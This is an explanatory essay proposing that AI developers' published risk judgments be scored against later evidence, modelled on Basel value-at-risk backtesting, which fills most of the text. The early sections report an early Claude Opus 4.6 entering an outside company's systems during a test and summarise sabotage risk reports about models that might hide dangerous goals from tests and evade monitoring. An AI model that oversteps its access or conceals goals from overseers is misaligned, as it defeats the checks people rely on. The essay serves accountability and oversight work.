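# Scoring AI developers' past risk judgments against later evidence

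## What is a developer's risk judgment, and why score it?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish conclusions about the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of its models contributing to chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August it raised its rating for that period to "low" after finding that its bioweapon filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

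The February rating is a *risk judgment*, meaning a developer's published conclusion about a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its behaviour or its overall risk. *Later evidence* is anything people learn after publication that bears on whether the judgment was right. It may concern an event that happened before the judgment. For example, Anthropic's filters were already off when it published its rating. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside company's systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic learned of it only in August, when staff gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer found a batch that their first search had missed. Those dates come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

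The word *exception* comes from banking, where it means a day on which a trading portfolio loses more than the bank estimated it would on a bad day. For AI, an exception is a scoreable judgment that later evidence contradicts. A judgment is scoreable only if some finding could count against it. Someone must also record the judgment's wording, the model version, the conditions and the test of failure before looking at the later evidence, or that evidence will bias the verdict. This dated entry is a *claim record*. A developer's claim records and their verdicts make up its *track record*.

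Even the February case needs careful scoring. Anthropic moved its rating by one step on a scale of words. It had left the contractor platforms out of its assessment entirely, but the staff who read the suspicious conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The score probably depends on whether the scorer asks if the filters covered all of the company's traffic or if anyone misused the gap.

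### Where developers publish their judgments

A developer usually publishes a *system card* with each major model. The card describes the tests staff ran, what they found, and the safeguards the company put in place. It contains many judgments, some about a single test and others about the model as a whole.

The card often also includes a more formal judgment, a determination under the company's own safety framework. In these policies, a developer commits in advance to certain responses if a model becomes dangerous enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk claims, counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of them contained *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The thresholds usually cover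 biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry shows how developers word such thresholds. A model reaches it if it can give novices (people with basic relevant training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it goes beyond what novices could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Under the same framework, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and a model at the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI has previously found that its o1-preview and o1-mini models reached "medium" risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats.

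Law has begun to rely on these thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Risk judgments depend heavily on words like "meaningful", and a developer can change those words. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. As The Next Web reported, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might well have led to the opposite determination under the old wording. A later reader who compares the two findings without checking the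 wording will wrongly assume that the standard stayed the same.

*Risk reports* are the longest and newest of these documents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. They avoided the term "safety case" because it would have implied that the company had reduced risk to a level fixed in advance, and they meant only to describe the risk as they saw it. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

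Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 states its judgment in nearly the same words and supports it with a detailed argument. Anthropic first describes the threat, in which a model with wide access inside a powerful organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions. It then defends four claims.

- Its ordinary training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that persist across situations.
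- Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason unobserved and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring is in place.

Anthropic adds that none of the first three claims is enough on its own to rule out dangerous goals. The argument continues with the safeguards, an assessment of eight routes to harm, and the overall rating. The public version is missing parts of the argument because Anthropic redacted text it thought would aid misuse or expose commercially sensitive information.

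Since February 2026, Anthropic has also been committed to periodic risk reports that cover its models together. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the interval as three to six months and lists the required contents, which include threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions. These reviews in effect require Anthropic to score itself to a limited extent. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the section on misaligned behaviour alone contains eight numbered claims, several of which give a likelihood in words, such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". An overall rating of "low" can therefore still be correct when one of the claims beneath it is wrong, or turn out to be wrong even though most of them hold.

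### The chain of reliance

A published rating stands at the end of several decisions, nearly all of which the developer makes alone.

The developer begins by testing its own model. The result depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. If they make only a half-hearted attempt, the model scores low and looks safe. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment on elicitation.

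Staff then compare the results with the threshold, and this usually requires judgment. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic called one of its own capability assessments "difficult and subjective", and gave that as a reason for writing a sabotage report for every more capable model instead of depending on such assessments. The comparison determines which safeguards the developer must add and whether it may release the model. Governments, business customers and the public then have to decide what to permit, buy or use, and most of them see only the conclusion and some supporting text.

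A mistake early in the chain carries through to everyone further along. Good tests do not prevent this, because a test score is not an estimate of risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate and that developers too often stop there. A risk estimate also needs to account for who might attack, what they would target and how the harm would happen, which benchmarks do not measure. Anthropic's February rating failed because its staff had not considered that harm could begin on the contractor platforms, and no amount of testing the model would have shown them this.

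Conventional risk management separates two tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which determines how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which decides whether that much risk is acceptable. An AI developer commonly does both and then writes the public account of each.

### Interest and access

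The developer also benefits from finding that a model falls below a threshold, because it can then release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it loses time and money and may not be able to launch the model. The amount of money at stake is growing. Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

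A developer's conflict of interest can matter even if no one falsifies anything. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026. In an essay quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take the level of care he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. As Mint presents it, Robinson's complaint is about pace and culture, and he does not allege that any particular finding was wrong. Hurried work could still tilt findings towards reassurance, because dangers take effort to find. However, Anthropic has published a correction that embarrassed it. The conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to check a developer's judgments, but it doesn't determine what they will find.

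Checking is hard because outsiders lack access. Touzet and colleagues list this asymmetry of information among the causes of uncertainty about AI risk, and give the example of researchers who cannot examine a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Outside reviewers narrow the gap when a developer lets them in, but the terms vary a great deal:

- For the 2025 pilot, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not passed a threshold for autonomy. METR endorsed the rating, with doubts about some of the argument. Its reviewers also warned that their practices would not withstand a developer who was trying to game the review.
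- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal report and nothing else. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.
- For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic handed over a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

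With that last, much fuller access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's case in the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". An ordinary reader would have struggled to reach either view from the public text. Even a reader who likes these reports has to take something on trust. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the August edition for disclosing a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, on the presumption that the company was not leaving out the worst.

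Bank supervisors faced the same two problems in 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. A bank that estimated lower losses could hold less capital, and it understood its model far better than any supervisor did. The Committee responded with *backtesting*, which compares past risk estimates with what then happened, and set higher capital requirements for banks whose losses exceeded their estimates too often. This approach is attractive for AI because the checker can compare the estimate with the outcome without examining the model's inner workings. But a bank makes a new estimate every trading day and learns the result by the next, while an AI developer publishes far fewer judgments, and evidence against one of them may take months to appear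 or never appear.

### Accuracy, promises and safety

People arguing about whether to trust an AI developer tend to conflate how honest it is about its commitments, how dangerous its products are, and how good its past risk assessments were. A track record measures only the last of these.

The most familiar complaints are about commitments. When Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026, critics objected that it had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. thezvi thought the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. If that is entirely right, it is a good reason to discount Anthropic's next promise, but it doesn't settle whether "very low" was the correct rating in February. A developer can also run every test it promised, publish on the promised date and still reach a false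 conclusion.

Judging whether a model is safe is different from judging whether its developer assessed the risk accurately. If a developer announces that its new system could help novices build weapons, and independent tests confirm this, the system is dangerous but the judgment was accurate. A developer can also misjudge a model that causes no harm, for instance by claiming that a safeguard would hold when it did not, but nobody with ill intent noticed. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic was correct about the overall risk but wrong about the threshold in the same assessment, and asking only whether the models were safe would miss that mistake.

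A developer's risk judgment is accurate to the extent that it matches what people later found. A developer can understate the danger or overstate it, as may happen when a company declares as a precaution that a threshold has been crossed. Overstatement also does harm, though the public has less reason to fear it. An official who reads the next "very low" risk rating usually cannot repeat the tests behind it, but she can look up how earlier ratings turned out if someone has kept the records.

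## How do bank supervisors score value-at-risk models?

A bank's *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that its portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets rules for backtesting these estimates. Many banks already backtested their models for their own purposes, but the Committee gave them a common method and specified that a bad result could raise a bank's capital requirement.

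A poor backtesting result can increase the capital a bank must hold. Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank's capital requirement for trading losses is the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times its average VaR over the past sixty business days. The factor of three is called the *multiplier*, and a poor backtesting result can raise it to as much as four. Many commenters on the proposal thought three was too high, and some argued that banks' models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept it, partly because a bank needs capital to cover losses that build up over a long period of bad markets, and partly because VaR models have known weaknesses. Large price moves happen more often than many models assume, volatility can change abruptly, and estimates based on end-of-day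 positions miss the risk of trading during the day.

### Counting exceptions

The bank compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that follows. A day whose loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. A formal count each quarter covers the exceptions from the most recent twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions over that time (1% of 250).

A bank's capital requirement is based on VaR for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, but the Basel Committee chose to test models by comparing one-day estimates with one-day results. It did so because a large bank's portfolio changes a great deal in ten days, and a gap between a ten-day estimate and the ten-day result might mostly reflect those changes rather than the model's accuracy. Daily comparisons also yield 250 results a year, while separate ten-day periods would yield only 25.

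Counting exceptions is crude, but it requires few assumptions. The main one is independence, which means that an exception on one day makes an exception on another day neither more nor less likely. If that holds, the chance that an accurate model produces exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. The probability of zero exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, so even a perfectly accurate model will rarely go a year without an exception, and a bank that never has one is probably overestimating its risk. The most likely count is two, at 25.7%. The probability falls to 6.7% for exactly five exceptions and 0.3% for exactly eight.

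### Where the zones begin

The Committee's *traffic-light scheme* sorts the possible counts of exceptions into three zones. A count in the green zone (zero to four exceptions) does not suggest a problem with the model. A count in the yellow zone (five to nine) may indicate a problem but is not conclusive. A count in the red zone (ten or more) almost certainly indicates a problem.

The boundaries come from adding up the binomial probabilities. The yellow zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. That number is five, because the chance is 95.88% for five exceptions and 89.22% for four. The red zone uses a 99.99% threshold, so it begins at ten exceptions.

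| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer | Multiplier in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 8.11% | 3.00 |
| 1 | Green | 28.58% | 3.00 |
| 2 | Green | 54.32% | 3.00 |
| 3 | Green | 75.81% | 3.00 |
| 4 | Green | 89.22% | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 95.88% | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 98.63% | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 99.60% | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 99.89% | 3.75 |
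| 9 | Yellow | 99.97% | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 99.99% (for 10) | 4.00 |

An accurate model has a 10.8% chance, or about one in nine, of landing in the yellow zone or worse over any given 250 days. The chance is higher than the 5% that the 95% threshold might suggest because the boundary count of five exceptions is itself in the yellow zone. The 10.8% is therefore the chance of five or more exceptions, which is 100% minus the 89.22% chance of four or fewer. An accurate model has only about a 0.03% chance of producing the ten or more exceptions that would put it in the red zone.

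If the sample is larger or smaller than 250, supervisors should recalculate the boundaries from the same formula.

### Two kinds of error

Because the number of exceptions depends partly on luck, a supervisor who judges models by it can reject an accurate model (a type 1 error) or accept an inaccurate one (a type 2 error). The Basel Committee calculated how often each error would happen if supervisors used a single cut-off. For the inaccurate models, it assumed that VaR covered only 98%, 97%, 96% or 95% of daily results instead of the required 99%.

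| Reject the model at | Accurate models wrongly rejected | 98% models wrongly accepted | 97% models wrongly accepted | 95% models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A cut-off at five exceptions rejects 10.8% of accurate models and accepts 12.8% of models with only 97% coverage. A cut-off at seven rejects almost no accurate models but accepts more than a third of the 97% models. A cut-off at ten accepts more than three-quarters of them.

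A model with 97% coverage instead of 99% substantially underestimates value-at-risk. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 97th percentile lies 1.88 standard deviations from the average and the 99th lies 2.33 away. An accurate estimate would be nearly 25% higher, and the bank would have to hold correspondingly more capital. Supervisors therefore have good reason to tell the two models apart, but 250 days of data are often too few to do so.

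No cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee rejected a single pass mark in favor of three zones. A supervisor can act almost automatically on counts that are very hard to explain by luck, ignore unremarkable ones, and ask for more evidence about those in between. The Committee admitted that the test was limited and imperfect, but preferred a clear framework to leaving everything to supervisors' judgment or giving banks no incentive to improve their models.

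### A bank with eight exceptions

Suppose a bank's ten-day VaR has averaged $30 million over the past sixty business days. With a multiplier of 3, its capital requirement is $90 million. At the next quarterly count, the bank has lost more than its one-day VaR on eight of the last 250 trading days. Eight exceptions fall in the yellow zone and raise the multiplier by 0.75 to 3.75, which brings the requirement to $112.5 million. Unless the bank persuades its supervisor not to apply the increase, it must hold another $22.5 million of capital. The exceptions drop out of the count after a year, and the multiplier can then fall again.

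The increase in the multiplier is meant to restore the bank's capital to what an accurate model would have required. Eight exceptions in 250 days imply that VaR covered 96.8% of results, close to the 97% model in the Committee's example. That model's estimates need to rise by nearly 25%, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier of 3 by about 0.75. Ten exceptions imply 96% coverage, and the same calculation gives an increase of almost exactly 1.

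The penalty is therefore fairly gentle, since it roughly corrects the understatement and adds little more. The calculation also assumes normally distributed results, but the Basel Committee acknowledged that real markets have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. The Committee wrote that this concern influenced the size of the increases, but the published figures are so close to those calculated from a normal distribution that they leave hardly any allowance for it. The multiplier also stops rising at ten exceptions, so it is the same for a bank with twenty-five, although the supervisor may stop that bank from using the model.

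An accurate model has only a 0.4% chance of producing eight or more exceptions, as the bank's model did. A model with 97% coverage has a 14% chance of producing exactly eight, more than forty times an accurate model's chance of producing that number. Five exceptions would have been much weaker evidence of a flawed model. An accurate model has a 6.7% chance of producing exactly five, compared with 10.9% for a model with 97% coverage and 3.6% for one with 96% coverage, so an accurate model is more likely to produce five than the 96% model is. Both counts fall in the yellow zone, which is why the increases within it rise with the number of exceptions.

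### Who has to explain the exceptions

In the yellow zone, the multiplier should generally go up unless the bank demonstrates that an increase is unwarranted. The Basel Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but it put the burden of proof on the bank to keep the incentives right. If the supervisor had to prove that the model was faulty, a bank could avoid the increase by being unhelpful.

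The Basel Committee also used the multiplier on models that had not yet failed any test. Some banks could model the price risk of individual securities but had no adequate method for sudden events and defaults. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* applied the equivalent of a multiplier of 4 to these banks' risk from individual securities, as if their models had already done badly in backtesting, until they could demonstrate that their methods worked.

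A bank that wants to contest an increase can backtest each trading unit separately and trace the problem to its source, or repeat the test at other confidence levels. It should also document and explain every exception. If VaR is $10 million, losses of $10.1 million and $40 million each count as one exception, but the supervisor should worry much more about the larger one.

The Committee sorted the possible explanations into four classes, with different consequences:

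- The model may lack basic integrity. Perhaps an overseas office reports its positions incorrectly, or a programmer has made an arithmetical mistake in calculating volatility. These are potentially the most serious problems. The increase should apply, and in severe cases the supervisor should consider withdrawing permission to use the model.
- The model may be too imprecise, for instance because it groups bonds into too few maturity bands. Every model simplifies, so some exceptions of this kind are normal. The supervisor should impose the increase if the bank's model is more prone to them than other banks' models.
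- The bank may have had bad luck, or markets may have moved in a way that the model did not anticipate. Even an accurate model misses 1% of days, and any model that learns from past prices will sometimes underestimate future swings.
- The bank may have lost money by trading during the day, after it calculated the estimate. The model need not be at fault, but the supervisor should still consider an increase.

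These classes distinguish a careless mistake from an honest miss, which a count alone cannot do. The overseas office also closely resembles the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February 2026 assessment.

The bank writes the explanations for its own exceptions and would rather blame the market than its programmers. A supervisor who oversees many banks can partly guard against this by checking whether the others had exceptions on the same days. The Committee similarly distinguished a correctable fault in one bank's model from a burst of volatility that nearly all models may fail to predict.

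Explanations count for much less in the red zone, where the supervisor should generally raise the multiplier to 4 automatically, start investigating, and require the bank to begin improving its model immediately. The Committee allowed for one excuse, a major regime shift in financial markets. If volatilities and correlations all change at once, even a good model may produce many exceptions before the bank can update it. The zones are based on the assumption that exceptions are independent, and ten with one shared cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten separate failures. The supervisor might then require only that the bank adapt its model as quickly as it can.

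The Committee wanted supervisors to accept this excuse only in "the most extraordinary circumstances", and it restated its commitment to an automatic increase in the same sentence. An increase that allows exceptions isn't fully automatic, but a looser allowance would have encouraged banks to claim after a bad quarter that market conditions had changed.

### Which loss should count?

A bank can measure its daily loss in two ways. *Actual* profit and loss is what the bank made or lost that day, including on trades during the day. *Hypothetical* profit and loss is what it would have made or lost that day if it had kept the previous day's closing positions unchanged. A VaR model estimates the risk of those fixed positions, so the hypothetical figure is a fairer test of the model.

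The two figures can lead to different verdicts. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million might lose $12 million on the positions it held the previous evening and earn $3 million on new deals during the day. The actual loss is $9 million, so a supervisor who looks only at actual results sees no exception, even though the model underestimated the loss on the positions it covered. On another day, the previous evening's positions lose $6 million and a trader loses $5 million on deals opened that morning. The actual loss of $11 million is an exception, but the VaR estimate did not include the new deals.

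In 1996, the Basel Committee urged banks to develop the ability to test their models against both actual and hypothetical trading results, but it let national supervisors decide which test to emphasise. It saw value in using actual results because a model can do its calculation correctly and still miss much of their volatility. It was particularly worried that steady fee income from customers could hide a failing model. The current guidance, *Basel Committee's Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, requires both tests and uses the higher count of exceptions to determine the zone. A bank with five exceptions on actual results and seven on hypothetical results scores seven. Banks must also leave fees and commissions out of both sets of results.

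### The current rules

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (chapter MAR32) contains the current version of the scheme. The yellow zone is now called the amber zone, but it still runs from five to nine exceptions, and the probability tables are the same as in 1996. The multiplier now starts at 1.50, rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.76 at six, 1.83 at seven, 1.88 at eight and 1.92 at nine, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone.

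These multipliers are about half the old ones, but they apply to a different measure of risk. Capital now depends mainly on *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases beyond a cut-off, which banks must calculate for a period of market stress. Supervisors still use VaR for the backtest. The penalties have barely changed in proportion to the multiplier. Eight exceptions raised it by 25% in 1996, from 3 to 3.75, and raise it by 25% now, from 1.50 to 1.88. The Basel Committee (2020) describes the add-on in its rules on calculating capital as a "built-in positive incentive" for banks to keep their models' predictions good.

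The largest change is that supervisors now also score each trading desk separately. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions in twelve months at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are lenient, since an accurate model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions, and both limits are 4.8 times that. According to the Committee's probability table, a desk whose 99% VaR actually covers only 95% of its daily results would stay within the limit of 12 slightly more than half the time.

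However, the penalty for failing is harsher than a higher multiplier. The bank must calculate capital for everything on that desk with the *standardised approach*, a method that regulators prescribe. The Bank of England describes this as simpler than internal models but typically more expensive in capital. A desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model's simplified valuations track the desk's hypothetical results closely enough. If qualifying desks account for less than 10% of the bank's capital requirement for market risk, the whole bank loses the right to use its model. Supervisors can also withdraw approval for the bank-wide model if it has severe integrity problems or falls into the red zone.

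MAR32 counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce either the VaR or the profit and loss for that day. Otherwise a bank could improve its score by leaving out data for its worst days. A bank can have an exception disregarded only if it shows that the loss came from a risk with too little price data to model, and that it already holds capital for that risk exceeding the whole loss. For example, if a desk loses €1.5 million against a VaR of €1 million, separate capital of €0.8 million is not enough, even though it would cover the €0.5 million excess.

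On paper, supervisors now have less room for leniency. In 1996, a bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase by proving that its model was sound. The current text, MAR32, states that the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in the amber zone. Neither MAR32 nor its guidance repeats the 1996 passages on the burden of proof, the four classes of explanation or the regime shift. But banks must still document and explain each exception, and before acting, supervisors should still encourage a bank in the amber zone to present more information.

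Canada and Japan have implemented these rules, while the United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The European Union is due to apply them from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announces three years of relief from that date, during which a failed attribution test will not affect a bank's capital. The United Kingdom will introduce the part on internal models on 1 January 2028, and banks there may keep using their existing market-risk models until then, according to the law firm TLT's *Basel 3.1 PRA policy statement key points and implementation dates*.

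Supervisors can backtest a model for capital purposes only if the bank is willing to use one, and few banks have chosen to use internal models under the new rules so far. Bank of Montreal and UBS both opted for the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the planned reforms to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

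### What the scheme depends on

Backtesting works for VaR because the bank has to commit to a number before it knows the result. A VaR of $10 million needs no interpretation, so the bank cannot claim after a loss of $12 million that it meant something else.

The result arrives within a day, whether or not anyone looks for it. After a year, the supervisor has about 250 comparisons, but she still can't reliably distinguish a model with 99% coverage from one with 97%. She would learn very little from twenty comparisons unless the model were terrible.

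The penalty for each number of exceptions is also fixed in advance. Eight exceptions, for example, increase the multiplier by 0.75, or by the modern equivalent. Supervisors still use judgment when they consider banks' explanations, but one who wants to be lenient has to depart from a published figure.

The Basel Committee did not use the scheme where these conditions fail. Banks also model the risk that companies and governments whose securities they hold will default, and they estimate the loss over a full year at the 99.9% level. An accurate estimate would produce, on average, one exception in a thousand years. The Committee accepts that robust validation through standard backtesting "will not be possible" for these models. Supervisors and banks instead rely more heavily on stress tests, scenarios that go beyond past experience, and checks of how much the estimate changes when the assumptions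 change. They work out the exact procedures together.

An AI developer's rating of catastrophic risk is more like the default model than daily VaR, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one is weak evidence that the rating was right. A claim that a safeguard will withstand attack is closer to VaR, because testers can try to break the safeguard as often as they like.

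## Did scoring make banks' risk estimates more honest?

Banks have faced backtesting penalties since the late 1990s, and many large ones publish how often their losses exceeded their VaR. Every bank in the main studies was subject to the penalties, so the studies cannot show what the estimates would have been without them. Economists have instead checked when the estimates go wrong. Many banks overstated their risk in calm years but understated it in the financial crisis, when banks short of capital understated it most.

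The most detailed evidence on under-reporting comes from *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017). The paper uses VaR figures and exceptions from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, a total of 497 quarterly observations. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

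| Period | Average exceptions per quarter | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 99% model | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 6.1 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Whole sample | 0.54 | 2.2 |

The banks had about a seventh of the expected exceptions before the crisis and almost two and a half times the expected number during it, so the twelve-year average alone would have made the models look sound. Six exceptions a year would put a bank in the yellow zone.

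### Bad models or bad incentives?

Markets moved violently from 2007 to 2009, so even a model built honestly from past prices would have failed more often. It is harder to tell whether some banks also understated their risk to reduce the capital they had to hold.

Banks had a reason to understate their risk. Suppose a bank reports a VaR 20% below the true figure. With the 1996 multiplier of 3, it holds capital of 2.4 times its true VaR, while an honest bank holds 3 times. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank should expect about eight exceptions over the next year. The penalty for eight exceptions only raises its capital to what an honest bank held all along, and until then it has held less. It also faces more scrutiny, and in bad cases it could lose permission to use its model. But it may have fewer than five exceptions and avoid the penalty. As Begley and colleagues point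 out, the incentive to underreport is strongest for a bank with little equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, because new equity costs that bank the most to raise. Raising capital may be easier by the time the penalty arrives.

To test this, they related the number of exceptions in each quarter to the bank's ratio of equity to assets at the start of that quarter. They included *fixed effects* for each bank and each quarter. The bank effects compare each bank with its own average, so a bank with permanently poor risk modellers doesn't distort the result. The quarter effects remove the influence of anything that hit all the banks at once, such as a market crash. A fall of one standard deviation in this ratio was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter, more than twice the sample average.

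Greater risk-taking alone cannot explain this. A bank in trouble may take bigger risks, but if its model were accurate, its reported VaR would rise too, and losses would still exceed it on one day in a hundred. There is also no obvious reason for unintentional modelling errors to cluster in the quarters after a bank's equity has fallen. Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understates its VaR by roughly 20%, the figure in the example above.

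The fixed effects don't rule out one innocent explanation. Some banks may have been less prepared for the crisis than others, so that they lost equity and had out-of-date models at the same time. The researchers think this unlikely because large banks update their models often. Yet Bank of America, one of the banks they quote, updated the historical data in its model only once a quarter until early 2008, when it switched to weekly. The researchers got similar results when they left out 2007, the year when models had the least time to adjust, and when they controlled for each bank's recent exceptions.

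Their other answer compares banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones, sorted by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with three or fewer could expect to finish the year in the green zone, while one with four to eight could expect to finish in the yellow. The fifth exception brings in the supervisor and raises the multiplier far more than any later one does. A bank just below the boundary therefore has a strong reason to report cautiously, while a bank just above it has little left to protect by doing so. The quality of banks' models should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four, since the difference is often luck.

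Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those below the line averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter and those above it averaged 2.48. Some of this gap would appear even if no bank shaded its estimates, because a bank with a bad model tends to have many exceptions both before and after any date. The better evidence for incentives is that the link between low equity and later exceptions was stronger above the line, and that the researchers found nothing comparable when they moved the line to arbitrary places. However, only 24 bank-quarters fell in the yellow group.

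The effect also appears almost entirely during the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. When the researchers excluded mid-2007 through 2009 and kept the fixed effects, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Banks may understate their risk only when capital is very scarce, or some of the result may come from unprepared banks after all.

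Work at the Federal Reserve gives the second possibility some support. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared large banks' VaR with standard GARCH models, which quickly raise their volatility forecasts after large price moves. In the crisis, the GARCH models had fewer exceptions than the banks, and those exceptions did not cluster. Much of the banks' failure therefore came from slow models, a problem that a textbook method could have reduced. The slowness may have been partly deliberate, since a bank short of capital has little reason to make its model respond faster, but a model can also be slow without any intent to deceive. Most likely, slow models caused many of the exceptions, and the desire to save capital added more at the weakest banks.

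### Banks that overstated their risk

A few years before the crisis, the worry was that banks overstated their risk. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. An accurate 99% model would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The researchers estimated that individual banks overstated their Value-at-Risk by between 19% and 79%.

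An inflated VaR costs a bank money because the bank has to hold more capital. Perignon and colleagues attribute the inflation to extreme caution and to the way banks combined the VaRs of different business lines, which made too little allowance for how rarely all the lines lose money on the same day. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, discussed similar caution in earlier research and pointed to another cause in the scheme itself. Supervisors raise the multiplier when a bank has too many exceptions but do nothing when it has too few.

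The cost of capital can reconcile this with the under-reporting. In good years a bank has capital to spare, so it can cheaply overstate its VaR to stay well clear of the yellow zone, but doing so is expensive in a crisis, when capital is scarce. Models fitted to past data produce the same pattern even if the bank isn't acting strategically, because their estimates stay high after a turbulent period and are low at the start of the next one. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found both errors at the same group of large US banks, whose VaR was too conservative before and after the crisis and had excessive, clustered exceptions during it.

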